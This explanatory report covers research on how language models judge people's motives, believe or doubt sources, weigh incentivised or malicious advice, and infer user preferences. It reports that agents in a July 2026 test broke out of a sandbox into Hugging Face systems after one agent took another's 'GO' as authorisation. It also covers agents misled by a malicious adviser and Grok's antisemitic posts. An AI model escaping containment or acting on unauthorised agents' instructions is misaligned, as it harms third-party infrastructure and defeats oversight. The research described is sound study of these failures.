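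Depending on the ending, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a hostile motive, such as revenge or a wish to embarrass the colleagues. Gemma did so in 0 to 1% of its completions. Its rate rose to between 55% and 93% when one added sentence gave Stephan a grudge. When the added sentence was about Stephan moving his favourite armchair, the rate was 0 to 7%, so the increase came from the grudge and not just the extra text.

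This is not a cynical reading of people, because Gemma inferred ill intent only when there was evidence of a bad motive. It may have given that evidence too much weight, since having a grudge doesn't prove that someone acted on it. The human participants never read the version with the grudge, so we can't tell whether 93% is higher than people would have answered.

Gemma's answers were again harsher about the employee who kept quiet. Every completion named self-interest, compared with 81% of the human answers. Its other free-text answers were less stable. When the employee reported internally, 35% of completions mentioned duty for the original story, but 72% did when the story included the armchair. The finding about hostility held despite that irrelevant change, but small differences between Gemma and people on the other motives are weak evidence of a real difference.

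### People's guesses are not the truth

The whistleblower studies can't show that models are naive and need to learn realism from people. Dr Bauer is fictional, so he has no true motive to check the ratings against, and the human ratings show only what people tend to think. People also tend to overestimate how selfish others are, as the trust games showed. If readers were too cynical about Bauer, the models' lower ratings for self-interest and hostility might be closer to how real whistleblowers think.

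Both experiments also use much the same situation, in which someone finds wrongdoing at work and must decide whether to report it. Models were presumably trained on a great deal of praise for whistleblowers. They might rate the motives of a landlord who keeps a deposit, or a friend who cancels at the last minute, much less generously. The probes covered only one model of moderate size, and Wu and Shi can't say whether Claude's similar ratings have the same cause.

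The extra virtue Gemma attributes to people is a problem whoever is right about Bauer. If a user asks an assistant why a colleague reported them, and it answers with more confidence in the colleague's kindness than its own reading of the story supports, the assistant is being polite instead of giving its judgment. The answer might be correct, but the user has no good reason to rely on it.

### Predicting what people do

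Researchers can check models' predictions of behaviour against what people actually do. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) used the dictator game from the previous section to test how well models predict the way people balance their own interests against others'. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly identified three kinds of people: those who keep the money, those who dislike unequal splits and those who are fully altruistic. But they consistently expected too little self-interest and too much altruism, so the charitable tilt was a mistake here, at least in these older models.

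Models can also be too trusting of what people say they will do. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 students in China playing a game against AI agents. In each round, both sides earned 2 points if they cooperated, but a player who defected against a cooperator earned 3 and left the other with nothing. Players could talk first, and almost everyone who announced a move promised to cooperate. In the rounds analysed, players broke 27.6% of those promises.

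Eight open models then predicted each player's move. In rounds where players had announced what they would do, the models were right 73% of the time when they saw only the earlier moves and 74% when they also saw the conversation. But seeing the conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when players kept their word and lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

In the most telling cases, a player announced a move they had not yet made in that game, such as when a habitual defector promised to cooperate. The players made the announced move 40% of the time. The models put the chance at 13% when they saw only the record of play and 69% when they also saw the conversation, so they were too cynical without the promise and too trusting with it. They lacked a sense of how far to trust a particular person's promise. These were fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and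 stronger ones may do better. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a separate study of one-off games in which GPT-5 predicted people's choices better than human forecasters on average, but was much less accurate about defection than about cooperation.

Models can also misjudge how sensibly people pursue what they want. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. Suppose one option is $40 for certain and the other is an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so someone who always chose the higher average would take it, but many people prefer the certain $40.

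When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the option with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, it expected less rational behaviour, and those predictions were closer to what people had chosen.

The researchers also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. For example, someone who takes one candy over a bag of three others probably likes that candy a lot. GPT-4o's inferences about 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences, because people also assume that others choose rationally. A model's account of someone's behaviour can therefore seem right to a user even when both are making the same mistake.

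Assuming that people act rationally can lead to cynical conclusions, even though a rational person may want only to help, because it leaves little room for mistakes. If people do what best serves their goals, a guest who missed a wedding must have preferred to be somewhere else. That reasoning gives too little weight to the possibility that the guest wrote down the wrong date. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 in experiments with gambles, candies and electric shocks, not everyday lapses like this one, so it's unclear how far current assistants reason this way about such lapses.

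### Believing and disbelieving

Models' tendency to call statements true or false varies so much that it is hard to describe as a general attitude to people, even though we might expect a model that interprets people's motives charitably to believe what they say.

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Models that reason before answering called 59% of the reviews truthful on average, and comparable models without that step called 71% truthful. Individual models ranged from 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 91% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, called far more reviews truthful than its non-reasoning counterpart, V3.

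The wording of the question mattered too. When the prompt asked only whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews truthful. When the prompt warned that a text might be deceptive, or said that half of them were, it called only about a third truthful on average. The general warning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 67% to 74.5%. That is much better than the 54% that people usually manage in lie-detection experiments, but fake hotel reviews are a special case. A model that can spot stock phrases in a description of a hotel may not be able to tell why a user missed a wedding.

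The setting can reverse the bias. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged most people to be lying in one of the interrogation experiments by Markowitz and Levine described earlier. But according to MSUToday (2025), the university's news site, the same model tended to judge people's statements about their friends to be true. It seems to have learned that people tend to lie in interrogations. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it didn't make the model any better at telling who was lying.

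Models may also judge people honest for poor reasons. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a model from Mistral explained its verdicts on true and deceptive texts. When it wrongly judged a deceptive text to be true, it often cited an honest tone, expressions of emotion or a consistent story, all of which a liar can supply. In one collection of texts, many of its false accusations rested on contradictions or gaps, which honest people also produce when they are upset or writing in a hurry. An assistant that relied on such signs would rate a fluent, heartfelt message as more credible than a muddled one, regardless of which was true.

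### What models represent about their own users

The people in these experiments were story characters, game players or strangers who had written reviews, but assistants also form assumptions about their users. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and found that its activations carried information about a user's age, gender, education and social class, even when the user had not stated them. Changing this information in the activations changed the model's answers, so the model was using it. In 2025, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, trained a decoder that answers questions about the user from a model's activations and is not limited to fixed categories.

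A model can guess someone's age or education without being cynical or charitable about their motives. Research on how models play games is more relevant. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) built a steering direction for how altruistic a model expects other people to be, using prompts that instructed the model either to assume that most people are generous or to expect self-interest. One of the self-interest prompts called for "realistic or pessimistic expectations", as if the two were much the same. In the trust games of the previous section, however, pessimistic expectations were unrealistic. A direction built this way could capture a hard-headed tone as well as the belief that people are selfish, so researchers would have to separate the two before using it to measure cynicism.

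A simpler approach is to ask the model what it assumes about a user. Cheng and colleagues did this and found that models often expect people to want validation. But Gemma's description of Dr Bauer attributed far more virtue to him than the probes detected in its activations, and a model's description of its own user might be flattering in the same way. To check this, researchers would need conversations in which they already know why the user asked, so that they could compare that reason with the model's description and its activations.

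## When does suspicion of a source make an assistant more accurate?

Suspicion of a source makes an assistant more accurate when the source stands to gain from what the assistant believes and the assistant knows how that would bias the source's advice. An assistant that suspects every source, or a whole class of them, can discard more good information than bad.

People are poor at judging from a speaker's manner whether the speaker is lying, and so are language models. But an assistant often knows other things about a source, such as who pays them. A hotel's website and a guest's review may be equally well written, but an assistant should still trust the guest more about whether the rooms are quiet.

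### How an incentive changes what advice is worth

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2025) models how much a listener should believe someone who may profit from giving advice. Earlier models mostly assumed that a speaker was either fully cooperative or an opponent, but this one allows anything in between.

The model starts with the speaker, who cares about two rewards. R_L is what the listener gets from an action, such as buying a particular phone. R_S is what the speaker gets from it, such as a commission. The speaker's overall reward is:

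λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

Here λ is the benevolence weight, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the speaker values the listener's interests relative to their own. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener's interests, and at λ = 0 only about their own.

Suppose one phone is worth $100 more to you than another, but the seller earns a commission only on the worse one. If the seller gives weight λ to your interests and 1 − λ to their own, they gain from misleading you when (1 − λ) times the commission is more than λ times $100. A stranger with a λ of 0.1 would gain from any commission above about $11, while a friend with a λ of 0.8 would need more than $400.

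For each thing they could say, the speaker then estimates how likely a trusting listener is to take each action, and uses those probabilities to calculate their own expected reward. The probability of saying something is proportional to exp(β × expected reward), where β measures how consistently the speaker pursues their aims. When β is high, they nearly always say whatever serves those aims best, and when it is zero, they choose what to say at random.

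The listener then reasons backwards from "buy A", asking how likely this speaker was to say it if A is the better phone and how likely if A is the worse one. They combine the answers with what they already believed about the phones, the speaker's incentive and λ, averaging over whatever they don't know. If the speaker would have said "buy A" in either case, the listener learns nothing about the phone from the advice.

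A commission weakens a speaker's recommendation of a phone because it provides another explanation for the advice. The listener then has less reason to think that the speaker recommended the phone because it is good.

### A worked example

A simplified case shows how much the listener's assumptions matter. Products A and B are equally likely to be the better one, and every adviser earns a commission on A. A share q of advisers are honest (λ = 1) and name the better product, while the rest (λ = 0) always name A.

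If A is better, all the advisers say "buy A". If B is better, only the dishonest ones do, and their share is 1 − q. After "buy A", the chance that A really is better is therefore:

1 / (1 + (1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q)

If 90% of advisers are honest, this is 0.91. If none are, it is 0.5, which is what the listener believed before asking. It never falls below 0.5, so a commission is at most a reason to ignore the recommendation, and a listener who concludes from it that the product must be bad is being too suspicious.

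"Buy B" deserves much more trust. In this example, only an honest adviser says it, and only when B is better, so the listener can be certain. Outside the example, an adviser might be mistaken, or might recommend the cheaper product now to sell something expensive later. Still, advice against the adviser's own interest is stronger evidence than the same advice from someone who has nothing at stake and may be careless. To use this evidence, the listener has to know which product earns the adviser a commission.

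Suppose a listener must choose between A and B, each of which is better half the time. Honest advisers recommend the better option, and dishonest advisers always recommend A. If 90% of advisers are honest, a listener who always follows the advice is right 95% of the time, because the advice is wrong only when the adviser is dishonest and B is better. A listener who assumes that no adviser is honest ignores the advice and is right half the time.

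Milder suspicion does no harm in this example, because "buy A" still slightly favours A whenever some advisers are honest. It does harm when the listener has another reason to prefer B. Suppose independent reviews put the chance that A is better at only 30%. Then "buy A" should change the listener's mind only if more than 4/7 of advisers, about 57%, are honest. Someone who thinks that half of them are honest will choose B whatever the adviser says. Here is how often each policy picks the better product:

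| | 90% of advisers are honest | No advisers are honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the advice** | 93% | 30% |
| **Always choose B** | 70% | 70% |

Suspicion lowers accuracy by 23 percentage points in one world and raises it by 40 in the other. The words "buy A" are the same in both, so the listener needs another way to estimate how many advisers are honest.

### How people weigh incentives

Oktar and colleagues tested the full model on 626 American adults, who imagined getting advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card story, the person recommending the card was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how much better the card was than other cards.

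Larger bonuses lowered the ratings, but less when the adviser was someone close. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the average ratings in the three stories correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. The median correlation for individual participants was lower, at 0.74.

People may use a simpler method than the model's. A much cruder rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence, explained about as much of the variation in people's answers. The model did better only at predicting how the effect of a bonus changes with the adviser's closeness.

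The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which the crude rule and the model should make different predictions. In all three stories, a large reward for the adviser was now good news for the listener. The adviser and the new customer shared the referral bonus equally, the houses with high commissions were ones that sellers had to sell quickly at a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

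People's trust rose with the incentive, as the model predicts. The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average ratings in each story, while the crude rule's correlated negatively, at −0.21 to −0.59.

Before the test, however, Oktar and colleagues explained to participants that the interests were shared, and they excluded 83 people who didn't understand this. The result shows that people can treat an incentive as a reason for trust when someone explains it to them, but they may not notice it in ordinary life. A shared bonus also gives the listener more money, so some of the higher ratings for the credit card may reflect the money rather than greater trust in the adviser.

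Even so, the experiment shows that an incentive is a reason for suspicion when the speaker profits from being believed whether or not the advice is good. People often make the mistake of distrusting anyone with a financial stake. A doctor whose income depends on patients recovering may have more money at stake than one on a fixed salary, but that is no reason to trust the doctor less.

### Language models in tidy stories and real adverts

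Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models similar tests. (The first author is Addison Wu, not the Wu of the whistleblower studies, and the team included Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths.)

In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at images of coloured circles and estimated how many more were blue than yellow. They then saw either a number another player had given as advice or that player's real answer, which they had "spied". On average, both models distinguished between the two, moving their estimates further towards a spied answer than towards advice. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it.

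Reasoning step by step made the models easier to influence. In three of four conditions they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people in the original study moved about 35%.

Another experiment used the stories about credit cards, houses and medicines. In separate conversations, each language model rated how benevolent the adviser was, how much the incentive was worth to the adviser, and how good the recommended option was. The researchers used Oktar's model to predict the third rating from the first two. The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models.

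Models that reason before answering did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.33. R1 scored 0.79 when deciding for itself but −0.14 when helping a user who had received the recommendation. Assistants usually help users, so that drop matters more than R1's average.

The last experiment replaced the stories with transcripts of 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. This raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31, a statistically significant improvement in 8 of 12 comparisons. The models generally did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details distracted them from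 the fact that someone was selling something.

These correlations measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. A model that was much too suspicious of everybody could still have a high correlation if it trusted friends more than strangers and people offered small bonuses more than those offered large ones. The researchers had no independent measure of the quality of the products in the YouTube adverts. Sponsors had paid all 300 speakers, so their motives probably differed less than those of a stranger and a romantic partner, and this alone could lower a correlation.

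### Newer models with a dishonest adviser

The models in those experiments are old, but newer ones can still be far too trusting. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Under the Influence*, one agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code, though the other agent had no power to give it.

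Sasha Robinson and colleagues, who wrote the paper, tested six models from different companies with an adviser whose aims were hidden. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on 24 tasks of three kinds:

- **Web navigation (4 tasks):** follow links between real websites to find a safe download of a video game, without reaching a site that carries a virus.
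- **Online shopping (10 tasks):** choose the best deal from real listings for the same item, without choosing a scam.
- **Code (10 tasks):** choose which of four proposed changes to a program fixes a security flaw, when the others leave the flaw in place or add new ones.

The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer. It was instructed either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice. The agent was told only that it was getting suggestions from an external adviser.

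Without advice, the agents succeeded in about 71% of tasks. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. The drop was largest in web navigation (50 points) and smallest in code (26 points). Success without advice did not significantly predict success under malicious advice.

A model could gain little from good advice and still do much worse with bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3.3 points from the helpful adviser, but with the malicious one its score fell 75 points in web navigation, the largest drop for any model on any kind of task. In code, its score fell only 10 points.

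The models could often recognise bad advice when asked to. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the models can evaluate advice but fail because they trust the adviser without doing so. They suspect that training models to please users is partly responsible, but they didn't test this.

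### Judging the advice apart from the adviser

If a model judges advice well when asked but doesn't do so unprompted, one solution is to ask it every time. Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", a program that runs three separate queries before each decision. The first extracts the action the adviser recommends. The second asks the model to rate the result of that action without showing it the adviser's message. The third asks what the model would do with no advice. A persuasive message therefore can't influence the answers to the last two queries.

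The harness keeps a running estimate of how far to trust the adviser, also written λ. In Oktar's model λ is a weight in the speaker's reward, but here it is closer to the probability that the adviser is helpful. It starts at 0.5, and the harness updates it as follows:

1. It turns the rating v into the likelihood of this advice from a benevolent adviser, (1 + v) / 2. The likelihood for a malicious adviser is 1 minus that number.
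2. It combines these likelihoods with the current λ by Bayes' rule, which gives a new probability, p, that the adviser is benevolent.
3. It moves λ part of the way towards p: new λ = λ + α × |v| × (p − λ). The researchers set α to 0.5.

Suppose the model gives the first recommendation a rating of −0.6. The likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8, so p is 0.2, and λ falls from 0.5 to 0.41. A rating of +0.6 would instead raise λ to 0.59. The |v| in the formula makes λ change more after a clear judgment than after an uncertain one.

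The harness then compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds at such tasks on its own. If the adviser and the model prefer different actions, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ.

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simple warning in the agent's instructions, which told it that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct. Under malicious advice, the harness regained 36.4 points and the warning 18.1. But when the advice was helpful, the harness cost 17.2 points and the warning 15.6. Adding these changes to the averages gives the following success rates:

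| | Helpful adviser | Malicious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | 91% | 31% |
| **Warning** | 76% | 49% |
| **Harness** | 74% | 67% |
| **Ignoring all advice** | 71% | 71% |

According to the paper's abstract, the harness retains the benefit of good advice, but it kept less than 3 points of that 20-point benefit. Robinson and colleagues explain that an adviser can do little to improve models that already do well alone, but can make their performance much worse.

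Under this formula, with a τ of 0.7, advice rated 0.6 raises λ only to 0.59, so the harness keeps the model's own choice even though the model has just judged the advice to be good. A single recommendation would need a rating of about 0.9 to raise λ from 0.5 to above 0.7, and none can raise it above 0.75. In the shopping and code tasks the agent makes only one decision, so unless λ carries over from earlier tasks, a good adviser has almost no chance to raise λ above τ.

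Whether a safeguard improves accuracy therefore depends on how common malicious advisers are. On these averages, the harness beats having no safeguard when more than about 32% of advisers are malicious. Above about 39%, ignoring all advisers would be better still. These thresholds are rough because they come from only 24 tasks. They also give all failures equal weight, and a user who would rather miss a bargain than lose their savings to a scam might want the harness even if malicious advisers were much rarer.

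The warning is never the best choice, whatever the share of malicious advisers. If half the advisers were malicious, it would raise average success by only about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the harness. It made models reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, much as making people suspicious helps them catch lies but also makes them disbelieve more truths. In the code tasks, agents warned that they might be dealing with a manipulator succeeded about as often under malicious advice as agents given no warning.

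The harness works only when the model can judge the recommended action for itself. If a model can't tell whether the advice is good, it should give a rating near zero, and λ hardly changes. But people often consult a source because they can't judge the advice themselves. In those cases the adviser's incentives are some of the best evidence available, and the harness doesn't use them.

### Assuming that the media are biased

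A developer can also instruct an assistant to be suspicious of a whole class of sources. In early July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI did this with its chatbot, Grok, by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the new lines on his blog. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok was to look for sources representing all sides and "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." xAI also told Grok that it did not need to repeat this to the user.

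The instruction concerns only viewpoints, not factual reporting. Many opinion articles are slanted, and looking for sources on all sides is a sensible response. But the instruction is much less useful than knowing that an adviser earns a commission on A, because it doesn't identify which way a given writer is biased. Grok therefore couldn't use it to recognise when a writer was arguing against their own interests or side. Criticism of a government deserves extra attention when it comes from a newspaper that usually supports that government, but a general assumption of bias would lead Grok to discount it too. Users who didn't know about the assumption also couldn't allow for it when reading Grok's answers.

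The suspicion was also uneven. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, in Fortune) reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that, like the media, has views to promote. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt. But xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, so this example doesn't show what the media line did by itself.

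The same caution applies to the antisemitic posts Grok wrote that week, in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Willison first guessed that the instructions about media bias and political incorrectness had caused them. xAI later blamed different, unpublished instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

xAI released Grok 4 a day or so after those posts, with a similar line about the media in its prompt, as Willison found. He also found that when users asked for its opinion on a controversial question, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had written about it. It had no explicit instruction to do so. A chatbot that presumed bias in journalists was thus looking for guidance from its owner, who had plenty at stake in many of these controversies.

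In mid-July xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* shows that the updated prompt kept the line about media bias. By February 2026, the prompt for Grok 4.2 no longer contained that line, but it still included an instruction not to rely on Musk's beliefs when giving opinions on contentious political topics.

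The New York Times compared answers from different versions of Grok and concluded that xAI had pushed them to the right. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the shift sped up on 11 July, when new instructions told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". This is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can change an assistant's politics. To find out whether the answers also became less accurate, someone would have to check Grok's factual claims before and after each change.

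### When only the label changes

An assistant can be suspicious of a group of people even if nobody tells it to be. In 2025, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four language models rate how far they agreed with short texts on social, political and health topics. When the models had no information about the author, they gave very similar ratings. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, all four models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed with them less.

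A label can be useful evidence. If a text praises a drug, it matters whether the author works for the manufacturer, particularly if the reader has to take the author's word for how well the drug worked. But someone's nationality is weak evidence of what they stand to gain from an argument about vaccination, for example. The models were also given the whole text. If a text includes reasons that the reader can check, the author's identity should matter less than for a bare recommendation to "buy A".

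To check for unjustified suspicion, a developer could have an assistant assess a text first without the author's name and then with it. If the assessment changes, the assistant should be able to point to an incentive or a record of errors that justifies the change. Being Chinese would not justify it for the author of an essay on vaccination, nor would working in the media for the author of most articles.

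Oktar and colleagues suggest that different assumptions about whole groups may also be one cause of political polarisation. Suppose two people hear the same official recommend a policy. If one thinks that officials from that party care about the public and the other thinks they care only about power, the two will draw different conclusions, even if both reason correctly from what they believe. An assistant that adopted one side's view of the other side's motives would have the same problem, and it could pass that view on to a great many users.

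### Teachers who hold things back

A speaker can also hide something for the listener's benefit. A maths teacher may give only a hint because the student will learn more by finishing the problem. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Skepticism* that instruction calls for neither naive trust nor blanket scepticism. They adapt Oktar's model to language teaching and add a number that represents where the teacher's aims fall between getting the current task right and building long-term understanding.

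Suppose a student shows an assistant a tutor's note: "Something is wrong with your verb. Look at the first word of the sentence again." A good tutor would write a hint like this, but so might one who couldn't be bothered to explain the mistake or wanted to stretch out the lessons to earn more. One hint is therefore very weak evidence about the tutor's motives. An assistant that looks for self-interest might still infer a bad motive from it, but it would do better to help the student use the hint.

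Chen and colleagues' test of vigilance shows how easily suspicion can be misplaced. It scores a model higher for revising a translation less after a teacher's deliberate correction than after accidentally seeing the teacher's own attempt. That makes sense for advice from a rival, who may want you to fail, but a teacher who wants the student to improve is more like the adviser who shares the referral bonus. The teacher has also aimed the correction at the student's mistake, so it should usually count for more than an answer the student happened to see.

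If a tutor corrects a student's grammar in a video and then recommends their own paid course, the assistant should be wary of the claim that the student needs the course. It has less reason to doubt the correction, because a tutor gains little by teaching bad grammar and the assistant can look up the rule.

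## Should an assistant believe what users say they want or what their behaviour suggests?

An assistant should usually take a user's word for what they want, and use their behaviour to predict what they will do and to choose a plan that will work. Behaviour is weak evidence about goals because the same actions fit many combinations of goals and mistakes. It is better evidence when the person had time to think and could easily have done something else.

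Suppose a user tells an assistant that they want to spend less time on social media. They also share their phone's screen-time report, which shows three hours of scrolling every evening, the same as last month. At least five explanations fit:

- **False statement:** they don't want to cut down, and say they do because it sounds good.
- **Self-deception:** they don't want to cut down, but sincerely believe they do.
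- **Weak will:** they want to stop, and know it while they are scrolling, but give in.
- **Habit:** they pick up the phone without deciding anything.
- **Changed mind:** they meant it at the time, but a close friend has since moved abroad and they now use the app to keep in touch.

When a user says they want to stop scrolling at night but keeps doing it, their behaviour shows what they really want if the statement was false or self-deceived, but their words do if the cause is weak will or habit. The cause also affects which help is right, since an app that locks the phone at ten could be just what a weak-willed user needs but would only annoy someone who has changed their mind.

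### One set of choices, two different goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires an assumption about how well they pursue their goals, and that no amount of observation can supply that assumption. An assistant relies on such an assumption when it uses revealed preference to conclude that a user who could have stopped scrolling but didn't prefers to scroll.

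They describe a person as a pair. The reward function, R, gives the value of each action to the person in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into actions, and contains all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work back to R and p.

Imagine that our user scrolls in bed when the phone is in their hand, but goes to sleep when it is in the kitchen. Here are two pairs of goal and planner that both produce this behaviour:

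| | Contented scroller | Reluctant scroller |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of scrolling** | 3 | 1 |
| **Value of sleep** | 2 | 2 |
| **Cost of fetching the phone** | 2 | 2 |
| **How they choose** | Takes the option worth most | Does whatever is easiest |
| **Phone in hand** | Scrolls, since 3 beats 2 | Scrolls, though sleep is worth more |
| **Phone in the kitchen** | Sleeps, since 2 beats 3 − 2 | Sleeps |

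If an assistant persuades the user to leave the phone in the kitchen every night, the contented scroller loses 1 a night and the reluctant scroller gains 1. The assistant cannot tell from the behaviour above which of the two the user is.

The same behaviour also fits a person whose values are the exact opposite of the contented scroller's, and who always picks the worst option by those values. That person would also scroll in bed, and sleep when the phone is in the kitchen. Any goal fits any behaviour, because we can always define a planner that turns that goal into those actions.

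Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann treated each explanation as a pair, made up of a goal and a planner that turns the goal into actions, and measured its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so a goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The simplest pairs include some absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and acts automatically, or one who wants exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake. A sensible account of a human being is probably longer because it has to describe many particular biases, though their argument for this is informal. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer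 was the shortest.

More observation helps an assistant work out what a user wants only if we add an assumption. Suppose the assistant asks the user in the afternoon where they want to leave their phone that night. Choosing the kitchen suggests that they scroll at night reluctantly, provided that people choose better in advance than in the moment. Someone who rejects that assumption can explain the same choice by saying that the user overrates sleep in the afternoon. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative", and they think people must share many of them, because people often agree about when a friend is acting irrationally.

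Speaking is also a kind of behaviour, so an assistant can infer what users want from their words only by assuming that people's statements about their goals tend to be true. This is reasonable in most conversations, since people know a lot about their own aims that a behavioural record, such as a screen-time report, leaves out.

### Why a hidden motive is hard to refute

Nothing our user does supports the cynical view that they only want to look like someone who is cutting down, because that view fits everything they could do. If they keep scrolling, a cynic might say that is what they really want. If they delete the app, the cynic can say they are showing off their willpower, and if they reinstall it, that the deletion was for show. If they deny all this, the cynic can say they are deceiving themselves.

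A sympathetic explanation can be just as hard to disprove. An assistant could keep believing that a user really wants to stop using an app but finds it addictive, even if the user had scrolled contentedly for ten years.

An assistant can test its guess about a user's motives by working out beforehand what each explanation predicts. Suppose a user says they want to cut down on something, and the assistant offers a lock that is hard to undo and that nobody else will know about. Suppose also that 80% of people who mean it would accept the lock, but only 20% of those who don't. If the assistant thought the user equally likely to be sincere or insincere, acceptance should raise its belief in their sincerity from 50% to 80%, and refusal should lower it to 20%. These percentages are invented, but an assistant that commits to figures like them can find out that it was wrong.

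### More engagement, less benefit

Social media companies also have to infer what people want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

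In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. While the considered self is interested, each post or video is worth v to it on average, but takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self is still interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p, which they call "moreishness", of hooking the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one.

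The considered self stays interested for 1 / (1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p / (1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. Therefore:

Items per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Welfare per visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
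|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **More interesting content** | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **More moreish content** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Even more moreish content** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

A company that sees visits grow from two items to three can't tell whether welfare has risen to 3 or fallen to 1. If p goes above 2/3, the considered self expects to lose by visiting and stays away. Engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

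The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and harms them only because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. If the more moreish videos are also more valuable, their welfare can rise with engagement for a while before it falls.

However, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self's preferences are the person's real ones. This is another normative assumption, and it can be wrong. For example, someone who resolves to read only serious journalism may be too hard on themselves about the gossip they enjoy.

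The paper also suggests ways to tell the two cases apart. A company can ask people how long they want to spend on the site and compare that with how long they actually spend. It can check whether longer visits come with fewer visitors. It can also interrupt the feed with a break. If many people leave as soon as the break appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. Our user's assistant could suggest the same test, with a pause after twenty minutes of scrolling.

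### What Twitter users said they wanted

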